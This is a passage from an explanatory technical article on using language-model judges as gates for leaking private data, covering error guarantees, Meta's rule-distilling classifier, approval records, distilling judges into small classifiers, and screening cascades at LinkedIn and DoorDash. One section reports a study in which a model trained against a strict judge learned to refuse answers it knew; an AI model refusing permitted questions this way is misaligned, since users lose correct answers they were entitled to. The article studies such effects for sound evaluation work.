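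For the privacy gate, an overall guarantee of agreement would be close to useless, because a judge that allows everything would meet a 99% target. The company needs separate guarantees for blocked and released answers, and the second requires a lot of reviewing. To show with 95% confidence that at most one released answer in 10,000 is a leak, reviewers would have to read 30,000 released answers and find no leaks. The current judge lets leaks through at almost exactly that rate, so they would expect to find three. A judge's leak rate has to be well below the target before the company can expect to prove that the judge meets it.

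Later methods decide more cases or suit other tasks. *SCOPE* asks the judge to compare two answers in both orders and averages the probabilities, so a preference for whichever answer comes first largely cancels out. With a target error rate of 10%, the accepted verdicts were wrong 9.7% to 9.9% of the time, and the judges decided between 25% and 98% of cases. The guarantee is weaker, though, because it holds on average over possible calibration sets rather than with high probability for the particular set a company has.

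The privacy gate checks one answer at a time. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) studies judges that do the same for factual answers. An unsure judge searches the web and tries again, and if it is still unsure, it gives no verdict. With a tolerated error rate of 20%, searching the web raised the share of cases that one judge decided from 7% to 82% on a difficult set of questions. At 5%, no judge decided more than about 2% of that set. Another model labelled the answers for these results by comparing each with a reference answer. Also, the strict guarantee on the error rate applies to a pair of thresholds fixed beforehand, but the main results come from trying many pairs. The paper reports a corrected version separately. The idea could still work well for privacy, where an unsure judge could look up whether an address belongs to the customer who is asking.

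There is a limit to what any such method can do with a weak judge. Suppose the judge is wrong on a share μ of cases and the target is α. At best, every case it passes on is one it would have got wrong. If it passes on a share a, the error rate on the rest is (μ − a) / (1 − a), and getting this down to α requires

a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

Kotte calls this the abstention floor. The company's judge is wrong on about 1% of answers, so reaching an error rate of 0.1% would mean sending at least 9,100 answers a day to people even with a perfect measure of confidence, and more with an imperfect one.

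All of these guarantees assume that live cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues calibrated their thresholds on answers from one group of AI models, tested them on answers from another, and still met the target in over 90% of runs. Both sets of answers came from the same collection of conversations, so this was a fairly mild test. Kotte took thresholds set on one dataset and applied them to another, in tasks such as answering questions and extracting names, and they missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold as feedback came in did no better. A guarantee that holds overall may still fail for a particular language. Methods such as *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) offer separate guarantees for different kinds of input, but the company would need labelled cases for each kind.

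*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) does not specify how people should handle undecided cases. A live gate needs a default for them, because the software has to block or release each answer even when no reviewer is on duty. Under the cost formula, if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the gate should block undecided answers when more than 2% of them are leaks.

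### Meta's system for classifying data

Meta has built several of these steps into a system that classifies stored data for its privacy controls. A field called "age" may hold a person's age, which needs protection, or the time until a cached file expires, which doesn't. A wrong label can leave personal data unprotected or put needless restrictions on everything that uses the field.

For each request, the software first looks for a matching rule, such as one that combines the owner of a field with the type of data in it. Rules settle about 85% of requests in a few milliseconds. A language model handles the rest, which takes seconds and about 400 times as much computing per request. The system therefore needs only about 15% of the computing it would need if the model decided every request, and the model accounts for nearly 99% of that. Raising the rules' share to 90% would cut total computing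 by about a third.

The model reads a short summary of the evidence for and against a label. The software first removes any existing privacy label so that the model can't copy it. Learned rules can't use the hidden fields either. A bug in the handling of hidden fields once stopped rules from matching. Requests went to the model instead, without any warning, and the rules' share of decisions seemed to level off even as Meta added more rules.

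Meta separates producing labels from improving the classifier. In the reference loop, people decide uncertain and high-risk cases, and the system stores each label with its version and origin. In the optimisation loop, Meta changes the prompts, the evidence the model sees, the routing and the candidate rules, and scores the results against the human-reviewed labels. The model's own labels never become reference labels automatically. One optimisation run seemed to be improving when Meta scored it against labels the same model had produced earlier, but scoring it against the frozen human-reviewed set showed that the apparent gains were a drift away from the policy.

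Three judges check the classifications and decide by majority vote. One classifies directly from the evidence, one criticises the evidence before classifying, and one ignores names and descriptions and uses only metadata, such as who owns the data and where it came from. All three use the same model, which is larger than the classifier's and deliberately different from it. Because the judges share a model, their agreement is better evidence that a verdict is stable than that it is correct. Meta measures correctness by calculating Cohen's kappa between the majority verdicts and the reference labels.

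These scores determine whether optimisation may continue. If Meta's controller software suspects errors in the labels, it widens the audit. If quality falls for two or more rounds, it freezes the changes and starts an audit. It has five states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Observing | Gathering evidence |
| Maintaining | Improving normally |
| Conserving | Gains are slowing |
| Pausing | There are concerns about quality |
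| Diagnosing | The labels or categories may be fundamentally wrong, so the loop halts and a person takes over |

The controller can recover from a pause, but it can't leave the last state by itself. It also stops runs that keep switching between two prompts without improving, which saves thousands of model calls each time.

New rules come from patterns in the reviewed labels and past decisions. A rule about a single field can become a candidate with only two supporting examples, as long as 80% of the matching cases have the same label. A rule that combines fields needs at least ten examples and 95% agreement. With exactly ten examples, that means all ten must agree, and even then the rule's true error rate could be as high as 26%. Meta therefore uses these thresholds only to find candidates, which then have to go through further steps:

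1. Meta tests the rule on human-reviewed labels that it held out. A rule that fails goes on a temporary blocklist.
2. The rule runs in shadow mode on production-like traffic, and the software records what it would have decided.
3. If the rule passes the checks on quality, coverage and regressions, it can go forward. A person must approve any rule that could change how Meta protects sensitive data.
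4. The software writes a new, unalterable version of the rules and switches the live system to it in a single step. Going back should then be a matter of switching to the old version.
5. Meta revises or retires the rule if the pattern becomes stale or quality falls.

Shadow mode prevented at least one bad promotion. A broad rule increased coverage, the share of cases that rules could decide, but lowered recall on a sensitive class of data. Meta tracks recall for each class as well as coverage, so it noticed the drop and narrowed the rule before the rule affected live decisions.

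People also review individual cases if the calibrated confidence is low, the judges disagree, or the possible label is rare and missing it would do serious harm. A further test removes one piece of evidence at a time, and a person reviews the case if removing a single weak signal changes the verdict.

Meta publishes no error rates for the system, so its account is good evidence that these controls can work together at scale but much weaker evidence of the system's accuracy. Because Meta distils the model into rules rather than a neural classifier, a reviewer can see exactly what each rule will do, and a case that matches no rule goes to the model. A classifier normally scores every input, even one unlike anything in its training data. Rules work better on structured records than on free text. In the running example, rules could find card numbers or compare an address with the customer's account,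 but it would be hard to write one that detects when a remark about a neighbour's parcel reveals the neighbour's order.

### Who approves a promotion, and what they record

Banks have long had to decide when a statistical model is ready for use. The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011, describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get things changed. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank that urgently needs a model sooner can limit its use or monitor it more closely. Sound practice also includes considering further analysis when a bank extends a model to a new purpose. Moving a judge from flagging to blocking likewise gives it a new purpose.

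The comparison is limited because the guidance is not enforceable and explicitly excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover an LLM judge even at a bank. It also excludes simple deterministic rules. It would probably cover a bank's distilled classifier, as long as the classifier didn't count as generative.

For the privacy gate, the engineers who tuned the judge could present the evidence, and someone who had no part in building it could look for weaknesses. The owner of the privacy policy should make the final decision, because it is a policy question how many good answers to give up for each protected address. Demotion should be much easier than promotion. Whoever is on call should be able to switch from blocking back to flagging immediately, since an unnecessary demotion mostly just gives reviewers more work.

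The company also has to decide which later changes need fresh approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem for medical devices that use AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer describe planned changes in advance, including how it will develop and test them and what effects they may have. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer needn't make a new submission for each change. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the plan's contents include acceptance criteria and checks that performance doesn't get worse in areas the change wasn't meant to affect.

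In the same way, the policy owner could allow engineers to reword the judge's prompt if the new version stays within the agreed error limits overall and in each language. A new underlying model, a new policy or a different threshold would need new approval. The plan should also limit how often engineers can use the frozen test set, because if they try 20 prompts on it, one may pass by luck.

A promotion record should state what the judge may now do and for which languages and kinds of data. It should identify the versions of the model, prompt, policy and gold set, and give the error rates with their intervals, the results from shadow mode, the decision threshold, and the weight given to each kind of error in setting it. It should also name the people who approved the promotion and list any objections and the results that would trigger a demotion.

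Each verdict needs a shorter record. Meta stores the label, the evidence behind it, any rule that matched, and the versions of the rules, prompt and context. In one review, Meta used such a record to work out why the system had labeled a piece of data as it did, without rerunning the model.

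## Training a cheap classifier on the judge's labels

A judge that controls a gate produces a long record of verdicts, which the company can use to train a much smaller model. The training is fairly routine, but it is harder to choose good examples beforehand and to check afterwards whether the small model agrees with both people and the judge.

### Preparing the examples

A random sample of live traffic makes a poor training set because leaks are rare. In the running example, 200,000 random answers would contain about 200 leaks. The judge would flag 180 of them along with 1,998 acceptable answers, so only about 8% of the examples labelled "block" would be leaks. A classifier trained on them would learn more about the judge's false alarms than about private data.

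The company can do better because the judge already reads all the traffic. Four reviewers can check one day's 10,890 flagged answers in a day, and about 900 of those answers are leaks. The corrected flags and a random sample of released answers would make a much cleaner training set, though about one released answer in 10,000 would still be a leak that the judge missed.

The company then has to remove from the training data any example that also appears in the gold set, because a classifier could memorise those cases and score well without learning the policy. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) describe a way to do this in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They used Llama Guard 3 8B, a model built to detect harmful content, to label about 97,000 prompts, and trained several small classifiers on the labels. Their software puts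 every prompt into a standard form, then deletes the training copy of any prompt that also appears in the test set. An optional second pass looks for near-duplicates. The privacy gate would need that pass, because some of its gold leaks involve invented customers from a test database. If the same customers appeared in the training data, the classifier could learn their names instead of the policy.

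Cruz Filho and colleagues also kept Llama Guard from labelling the test set, because the scores would otherwise have measured agreement with Llama Guard instead of accuracy. The test labels come from public benchmarks with different categories, but the researchers did not measure how well the converted labels match human judgment.

Rare violations usually need extra weight in training. Cruz Filho and colleagues multiply the penalty for missing a rare category by the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, up to a maximum of 12. They tested three parts of their method on a small network, and only this one clearly mattered. Without it, the network flagged fewer prompts overall, catching 26% of harmful prompts instead of 49% and wrongly flagging 9% of harmless ones instead of 17%. The decision threshold was 0.5 in both cases, so lowering it might have recovered some of the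 loss without reweighting.

### Training on labels or on probabilities

Let y be 1 if the judge's label is "block" and 0 if it is "allow", and let q be the classifier's probability of "block". The usual loss for such hard labels is

L_hard = −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

Training adjusts the classifier to make the average loss small. If the judge also supplies a probability p, it can take the place of y:

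L_soft = −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

If the judge gives the answer about the neighbour's parcel a 60% chance of being a leak, the hard label is "block", and the loss keeps falling as the classifier's predicted probability q rises towards 1. With the 60% itself as the label, the loss is lowest at q = 0.6 and rises from 0.67 to 0.98 as q goes from 0.6 to 0.9. Training on probabilities therefore preserves how close the judge's decision was, which hard labels discard.

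The choice between hard labels and the judge's probabilities matters less with more data. If the judge blocks 60% of a large number of similar answers, a classifier trained on hard labels will also learn a score of about 0.6 for them. A classifier trained on probabilities needs fewer examples to learn this, but it also learns the judge's overconfidence. Probabilities may add little if the judge writes out its reasoning first, because they are often close to 0 or 1 by the time it gives a verdict. The company could instead run the judge several times on each answer and use the share of "block" verdicts, though this costs more.

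*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) reports a large benefit from training a job-search ranker on softer targets, made by converting a judge's grades into values between 0 and 1. The ranker's NDCG, which rewards putting the best results near the top and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.758 with the original grades to 0.842 with the softer targets. Because these targets came from the judge's grades and not its confidence, there is no equivalent for a judge that only blocks or allows. *Scaling Up Large Language Models Serving Systems for Semantic Job Search* (Behdin, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss for the same kind of training as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This loss differs from L_soft only by a constant that does not depend on the classifier, so it leads to the same result.

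Human labels can also go directly into the training. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues' 2015 version of distillation, as Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, describe it, minimises a weighted sum:

L = α × (loss against true labels) + (1 − α) × (loss against the teacher's probabilities)

Here the "teacher" is the larger model. The company could use its reviewers' corrected labels in the first term, as long as none come from the frozen test set.

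### Choosing a threshold and testing the result

A classifier trained on the judge's uncorrected labels estimates the chance that the judge would flag an answer, not the chance that it is a leak. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 1 would mean only that the judge would certainly flag the answer, and about 8% of flagged answers are leaks.

Weighting the rare class changes the scores further. With a weight w on "block" examples, the score that minimises the loss is

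q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

where p is the probability that the judge flags the answer. A random sample of the company's traffic has about 91 "allow" labels for each "block" label, so the square-root rule gives a weight of about 9.5. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a p of just under 0.1. The company therefore can't apply the threshold from its cost formula directly to the classifier's scores. It has to choose the threshold using human-labelled answers that it has set aside for tuning.

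Those answers have to include many acceptable ones. Cruz Filho and colleagues left their threshold at 0.5 because the set they could have used for tuning contained only harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold on that set would have caught more harm without revealing any increase in false positives.

For the final test, the company runs both the classifier and the judge on the frozen gold set, measures each one's sensitivity and specificity against the human labels, and compares the results.

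### What kind of classifier to train

A text encoder reads a text once and outputs a score. A small language model can do the same or write its verdict as text. Cruz Filho and colleagues trained both kinds on the same labels and compared them with a simple model based on counts of words and character sequences:

| Model | Parameters | False alarms on harmless prompts | Average F1 on adversarial prompts | Time per prompt on an ordinary processor |
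|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and character counts | – | 25.2% | 0.53 | 1 ms |
| MiniLM, a text encoder | 22 million | 20.7% | 0.60 | 8 ms |
| DistilBERT, a text encoder | 66 million | 10.3% | 0.62 | 24 ms |
| Qwen2.5, a small language model | 500 million | 3.8% | 0.57 | 128 ms |
| Llama Guard 3, the source of the labels | 8 billion | 4.8% | 0.59 | Seconds |

The small language model had the lowest false-positive rate, but it stopped only 71% of the harmful prompts in the test, compared with 77% for DistilBERT and 74% for Llama Guard. All the models used a threshold of 0.5, so part of the difference may come from where that threshold falls for each model. On the company's traffic, a false-positive rate of 3.8% would mean about 38,000 wrongly blocked answers a day, nearly four times as many as the judge blocks now. The real number would probably be lower, because the researchers deliberately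 chose many harmless prompts that looked harmful.

Larger models benefit more from large training sets. In *AutoRelAnnotator*, Rokon, Desai and colleagues (2026) at Walmart trained three models to grade how well products match searches. With 50,000 examples, a text encoder with 184 million parameters was 81.3% accurate and a language model with 8 billion was 79.3% accurate. With 1.2 million examples, the language model was more accurate, at 88.9% compared with 87.5%, but it took 200 milliseconds per item and the encoder took 5. The researchers don't say that a judge supplied the training labels, so this is better evidence about model size than about distillation.

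A probe is a very small classifier, often a linear one, that reads a larger model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. If the company runs its own assistant, the model has already computed those numbers by the time it answers, so a probe adds almost no delay. But the company would have to train a new probe whenever it changed the assistant, and it can't use one if another firm runs the model and keeps the activations private. Probes can work with few labels. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) fitted a probe to 750 labelled questions to decide when a language model should decline to answer. On two datasets the probe did about as well as training the language model itself with an answer key, and on a third it did better. Detecting leaks is a different task, so the company would have to test a probe on it.

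Written rules, like those Meta distils from its classifier's decisions, are the easiest to inspect but suit free text less well.

For the privacy gate, a text encoder would be a sensible first choice. The company could compare it with the word-count model to check whether the encoder is worth its extra cost. Whichever kind the company chooses, the classifier needs the same information as the judge. If the judge is given the customer's account but the classifier is given only the answer, the classifier can't distinguish the customer's own address from somebody else's.

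### What agreement with the judge implies

Many teams test a distilled classifier only against the judge. Let a be the share of cases on which the classifier and the judge disagree, b the share on which the judge and people disagree, and d the share on which the classifier and people disagree. When the classifier matches the judge and the judge matches people, the classifier also matches people. Every disagreement between the classifier and people must therefore involve at least one of the other two disagreements, so d ≤ a + b. The same reasoning gives a ≤ d + b and b ≤ d + a. Together,

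|a − b| ≤ d ≤ a + b

If the classifier's labels differ from the judge's on 5% of cases, and the judge's differ from people's on 8%, then the classifier's differ from people's on 3% to 13%.

For yes-or-no labels, the exact figure depends on how often the classifier corrects the judge. If c is the share of cases on which the judge is wrong and the classifier is right, then

d = a + b − 2c

Agreement reaches 97% only if the classifier corrects a mistake every time it disagrees with the judge. If its disagreements were independent of the judge's mistakes, c would be 0.4% and agreement would be 87.8%, close to the worst case.

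*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes How2Judge, a small judge with 8 billion parameters that decides whether a set of instructions contains a failure serious enough to stop the reader from reaching the goal, such as leaving out a legally required waiting period. GPT-5 labelled 73,000 sets of instructions, and the researchers trained How2Judge on those labels after removing any overlap with 200 cases that three people had labelled. On the 200 cases, How2Judge agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time and with the majority label from the three people 80.5% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the majority label 83.0% of the time.

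GPT-5's agreement with people and How2Judge's 90.5% agreement with GPT-5 imply only that How2Judge agrees with people between 73.5% and 92.5% of the time. Its measured agreement was 80.5%. How2Judge disagreed with GPT-5 on 19 cases, correcting a mistake in 7 and making a new one in 12. That difference could easily be due to chance, so we can't tell whether How2Judge is really worse than GPT-5. How2Judge's true agreement with people could be anywhere from about 74% to 85%.

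How2Judge is useful for comparing AI models. In a check on commercial models, it ranked them in the same order as three much larger judges did. It would make a poor gate, though, because it flagged nearly one in five of the instructions that people considered sound.

The bound can also be misleading when violations are rare. A classifier that never flags anything agrees with the company's judge on 989,110 of a million answers, or 98.9%. The judge is wrong on about 1.0% of answers, so under the bound the classifier's error rate is between 0.08% and 2.1%. Its actual error rate is 0.1%, near the low end of that range, even though it misses every leak.

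The company should therefore apply the bound to leaks and acceptable answers separately. The judge misses 10% of leaks. If the classifier disagrees with the judge on 5% of the gold leaks, it misses between 5% and 15% of them. The classifier that never flags would disagree with the judge on 90% of leaks, which would make the problem obvious.

### LinkedIn's chain of judges

At LinkedIn, Le and colleagues used distillation twice, first to make a cheaper judge and then to make a model fast enough for live search. Their judge, OpenAI's o3, grades how well a job or a member's profile matches a search, from 0 to 4. It grades attributes such as job title and location separately, and fixed rules combine the grades. LinkedIn suppresses results with a grade of 0 or 1, so a wrong grade can hide a good match.

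Before distilling the judge, the team calibrated it on a few hundred examples labelled by experts from the product team. During calibration, experts report cases where the written policy contradicts their own sense of a good match. If experts disagree, the team checks whether the policy is unclear. If the judge disagrees with a human label, the team checks whether the human missed something, and if the judge reasons inconsistently, it looks for a gap in the policy.

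For example, experts disagreed about seniority until the team added to the policy that someone searching for senior software engineer jobs would prefer a staff engineer job to a managerial one. The policy also required the judge to interpret ambiguous searches as favourably as possible, such as "Spencer Construction", which might be a company or a builder called Spencer. The judge applied this rule inconsistently and often graded too generously, so the team told it to use the most likely meaning instead.

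For people search, the loop raised the kappa between the judge and the experts from 0.67 to 0.77:

| Change | Kappa afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.67 |
| Correct human labels that the judge had disputed | 0.71 |
| Clarify how to grade matches on a person's name | 0.73 |
| Fix the grading of industries after the judge invented evidence | 0.75 |
| Standardise the grading of profiles that don't belong to people | 0.77 |

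This kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The largest gain came from correcting labels that differed from the judge's, and checking only disagreements tends to make a judge look better. The later changes also addressed problems found in the examples used to calculate kappa. The clearer policy is probably a real improvement, but Le and colleagues report no score on new cases from outside the loop, so the kappa of 0.77 may be too high.

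LinkedIn then used the judge to grade 312,000 examples and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on its output. The examples came from real searches and from the longer, more natural questions that LinkedIn hoped people would start asking. The resulting "Student Judge" costs 1/92 as much to run as o3. LinkedIn estimates that even the cheapest human labelling would cost 154 times as much as the Student Judge, so o3 saved only about 40% compared with that labelling.

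| Who is compared | Kappa, job search | Kappa, people search |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Judge with experts | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Student Judge with experts | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Student Judge with judge | Not given | 0.81 |

Borisyuk and colleagues report an agreement of 0.77 between the Student Judge and people. The original judge has the same figure in people search, so the Student Judge's figure may be a mix-up.

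The Student Judge's kappa with experts on people search rose from 0.54 to 0.56, then to 0.67 and finally to 0.73. Le and colleagues list three main changes: adding examples with grades below 4, replacing LoRA with full fine-tuning, and improving the judge that supplied the labels. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone, whereas full fine-tuning changes all the model's parameters. If the gains came in the order of that list, full fine-tuning helped most and the better judge added the last 0.06 or so, which suggests that better labels can help even after the training method has improved. The F1 scores fit this order. During the first gain, F1 for poor matches rose from 0.61 to 0.66 while F1 for good matches barely moved, as we would expect from adding examples with low grades.

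LinkedIn uses the Student Judge to test new versions of its search before launch. It once revealed a 16% drop in good results for searches about companies, and it helped cut the time to choose between candidate versions from two weeks to three days.

The Student Judge is still too slow for live search, so LinkedIn trained a smaller online model from it. The team started with a 600-million-parameter model and removed about 40% of its parameters. The online model's kappa against the Student Judge is 0.767. Le et al. report no comparison between the online model and human labels. Borisyuk et al. and Behdin et al. describe LinkedIn's rankers in more detail and also evaluate them against labels from other models.

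The online model's kappa with experts could be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.96, a range that includes LinkedIn's target of 0.7 for the Student Judge. This estimate assumes that the chance level is similar for every pair of graders and that the Student Judge does about as well on both sets of cases. This version of kappa equals 1 minus the average difference between two sets of grades divided by the difference expected by chance. The average difference obeys the same inequality as the disagreement rate, so the online model's 1 − κ with experts is at least 0.27 − 0.233, or about 0.04, and at most 0.27 + 0.233, or about 0.50.

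Two experiments on users of job alerts provide some indirect evidence. The online model cut the share of poor matches among the top ten results by 29% and 51%. The Student Judge labelled the matches, so any error the online model had learned from it would have counted as a success. But the number of daily users, which doesn't depend on any judge, also rose by 0.12% and 0.13%. The online model probably improved the alerts overall, though we can't tell which good jobs it hid.

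That may be enough for a search engine, but it would not be enough for the privacy gate, because the person whose address leaks usually isn't the customer who sees it. The company should compare the last model in the chain with human labels, even if each model agrees closely with the one before it.

More data from the judge won't settle the question either. Borisyuk and colleagues increased the ranker's job-search training set from 200,000 to 8 million examples and found no improvement beyond that. They concluded that further progress would probably require changing the model or how they supervised it.

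### Which of the judge's mistakes the classifier learns

A classifier can be more accurate than the judge that labelled its training data. Suppose the judge's mistakes had nothing to do with the content of an answer. It would flag every clear leak with probability 0.90 and every clearly acceptable answer with probability 0.01. More generally, if an answer has probability r of being a leak, the judge would flag it with probability

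0.01 + (0.90 − 0.01) × r

This rises with r, so the labels still rank answers correctly on average. With enough examples, a good classifier would learn scores near 0.90 for clear leaks and 0.01 for clearly acceptable answers, and any threshold between those scores would separate the two groups. It would make almost no mistakes on clear cases, even though most of the "block" labels in its training data were wrong.

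Real judges make mistakes that follow patterns. If the company's judge flags answers because they contain the customer's own order number, the classifier will learn to treat order numbers as a reason to block. Training on more labels from the same judge will only reinforce this error.

A classifier can also exaggerate a pattern in the judge's labels. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 60% of answers containing order numbers, and nothing distinguishes these from the other 40%. The classifier's best score for each answer with an order number is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 would block them all. With the weight of 9.5 calculated earlier, the same threshold would block them all even if the judge flagged only 10%.

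Yue and Vance observed something similar in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. They trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a judge deciding which answers earned a reward. They made the judge strict, so it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. On the 750 training questions, it rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously known when tested on new questions. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it hadn't forgotten most of them.

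To test the cause, the researchers copied a different judge's verdicts and changed only the 12 about former states. Llama refused 31% of questions about the unseen capitals when all 12 verdicts were acceptances, 85% when four were rejections, and 97% when all 12 were rejections. The model's overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem.

Arbitrary mistakes had almost no such effect. In another experiment, the grader accepted 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula unrelated to their meaning. After training, it accepted about 84% of the models' wrong answers to the training questions but only 35% to 36% on new questions, about the rate expected by chance. The models had memorised the grader's individual mistakes without learning a general rule. Reinforcement learning may exaggerate patterns more than ordinary distillation does, so these percentages may not apply to a privacy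 classifier.

Evidence from distillation itself supports this. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tests small models that sort jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. In all 30 pairings of a small model with a larger teacher, the small model repeated more of the teacher's mistakes when distilled than when trained alone. This happened even where the small model trained alone was better than the teacher.

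*CHSM8* (2026) distilled a labeller of chess games with 31 billion parameters into one with 1 billion. The small labeller agreed with the large one slightly better than the large one agreed with itself on a second run, because the small one's output no longer varied at random. But it had the same error rate as the large one, with about 4.5% of its labels contradicting the reference facts. A repaired version reduced this to 0.5%.

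Correcting the labels does not always help as much. Cruz Filho and colleagues noticed that Llama Guard often failed to flag private data, so they added the correct category to 1,711 synthetic examples. They tested these and other corrections on one small network, and its overall scores did not clearly change. On sensitive information, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.39, and the three main small models scored between 0.37 and 0.42. The researchers suspect that the category's definition is part of the problem, which would limit the gain from better labels.

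Whether a model should copy its teacher as closely as possible seems to depend on the teacher. Stanton and colleagues found in 2021 that image classifiers often failed to match their teachers closely, even when both had the same architecture. With a teacher of the same size, adding more training images made the new model agree with the teacher more but lowered its accuracy, because it had started out more accurate than the teacher and copying removed that advantage. With a stronger teacher made of three networks, closer agreement went with slightly higher accuracy.

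Later results are mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that models that matched their teachers more closely gained more from distillation, although none matched perfectly. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that this relationship was weak in language models and not statistically significant. High agreement with the judge is therefore most desirable when the judge is much better than a classifier trained without it. Where the judge has a known blind spot, the company should want the classifier to disagree with it, and can only check this with human labels.

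## Placing a cheap classifier in front of, or instead of, the judge

A company that has both a judge and a distilled classifier can run the classifier on every answer and the judge on only a small share, since the judge costs about a hundred times as much per answer. The company then has to decide which answers to send to the judge, because the classifier's verdict is final for the rest.

### Three arrangements and one rule

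The classifier gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that a leak is more likely. The company chooses a low threshold and a high threshold, and the gate follows this rule:

- If the score is below the low threshold, release the answer.
- If the score is above the high threshold, block it.
- If the score is in between, let the judge decide.

If the two thresholds are equal, no score falls between them and the classifier decides everything. If the company sets the high threshold above 1, the classifier acts as a screen. It releases answers with low scores and passes the rest to the judge, but can't block anything. If the thresholds are different and both between 0 and 1, the classifier decides the clear cases at each end and the judge decides the ones in between. The probabilities of 0.004 and 0.8 calculated earlier, for a reviewer who is always right, are thresholds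 of this kind. A judge that makes mistakes is less useful, so the band of scores worth sending to it is narrower.

In the running example, suppose 50,000 of the day's million answers score above the low threshold, including 950 of the 1,000 leaks. Suppose 500 of them also score above the high threshold, and 450 of those are leaks. The judge catches 90% of the leaks it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable answers. For now, assume that its mistakes have nothing to do with the classifier's. If the classifier costs 1 unit per answer and the judge costs 100, the options compare like this:

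| Arrangement | Average cost per answer | Leaks stopped | Good answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads everything | 100 | 900 | 9,990 |
| Classifier alone, blocking above the high threshold | 1 | 450 | 50 |
| Classifier alone, blocking above the low threshold | 1 | 950 | 49,050 |
| Classifier screens, judge decides the flagged answers | 6 | 855 | 490 |
| Classifier decides both ends, judge decides the middle | 5.95 | 900 | 540 |

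The cost of the screen comes from

average cost = classifier's cost + share escalated × judge's cost = 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6

To be stopped, a leak has to get a flag from both evaluators, so

overall sensitivity = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

At PayPal's prices, the screening cascade would cost about $375 a day, compared with $6,300 for the judge alone, but the cascade would stop 45 fewer leaks.

Letting the classifier block the 500 highest-scoring answers saves only about $3 a day in judge calls, because leaks are rare. In the table, it also stops 45 leaks that the judge would have wrongly cleared. The real number is probably smaller, because the judge usually also catches the leaks that the classifier detects easily. A high threshold saves more money where violations are common. *HALLMARK* (2026) uses such a threshold to check whether citations are real. A conventional program marks each citation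 as verified, hallucinated or uncertain, and a language model with search tools investigates only the uncertain ones. The language model settles about half of these. Flagging the rest catches more fake citations but raises the false-positive rate by two to six percentage points, so the user has to decide what happens to cases that neither stage can settle.

The figure of 490 wrongly blocked answers is probably too low. If the classifier learned the judge's mistakes in training, many of the 9,990 acceptable answers that the judge would wrongly flag will be among the 50,000 that the classifier sends to the judge. The judge will then block them as before, and at worst the classifier would prevent no wrong blocks. *Agentic Security* (2026) makes this point about tools that search for security holes. The false-positive rates of two stages multiply only if the stages err independently, and a second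 stage that repeats the first one's errors adds nothing. The paper recommends that the second stage come from a different provider, use a different kind of evidence, or be a fixed rule. For example, the privacy gate could compare any address in an answer with the customer's account.

The cascade loses less sensitivity when the classifier and the judge miss the same leaks. If the judge would also have missed the 50 leaks that the classifier misses, the cascade stops 900, as many as the judge alone. If the two never miss the same leak, it stops 850.

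### The classifier owns the releases

In a screening cascade, the classifier makes almost all the decisions to release an answer. The cascade still looks cautious because only the judge can block one. In the example, the classifier releases 950,000 answers a day that the judge never reads. Of the 145 leaks that get through, the judge wrongly clears 95 and the classifier releases 50 on its own. A perfect judge would stop only the 95, because the other 50 never reach it.

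The classifier therefore makes the final decision on every answer it doesn't flag, and at a privacy gate, a wrongly released answer can expose somebody's address. Before using the classifier as a screen, the company needs the same evidence about missed leaks as it would need to let the classifier decide everything at that threshold, but the evidence about false alarms can be weaker.

DoorDash, a food-delivery company, runs a cascade of this kind on the roughly 4 million chat messages its customers and couriers exchange each day (Pereira, 2025, *SafeChat*). At first, a free moderation service with a very low threshold cleared about 90% of messages, a fast language model checked the rest, and a slower, more precise one made the final decision. After several months, the company had about 10 million data points and used them to train its own classifier, which replaced the first two layers. The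 classifier now handles 99.8% of messages alone, mostly in under 300 milliseconds. The others can take up to three seconds.

In a later talk, also called *SafeChat*, Pereira compares the classifier to an airport metal detector, which only picks out people for a closer look, and calls it "not a final judge". That is true of the messages it flags. If a message's "unsafe" score is 0.5 or less, however, the software delivers it without consulting the language model. At 99.8%, that means almost 3.99 million messages a day go out on the classifier's verdict alone. (The talk says only that less than 10% of messages reach the language model, so the share may have changed.)

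DoorDash saw about half as many incidents of verbal abuse after it introduced the system. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but a fall that large is reasonable evidence that the system as a whole helps. The comparison doesn't measure how many abusive messages the classifier lets through.

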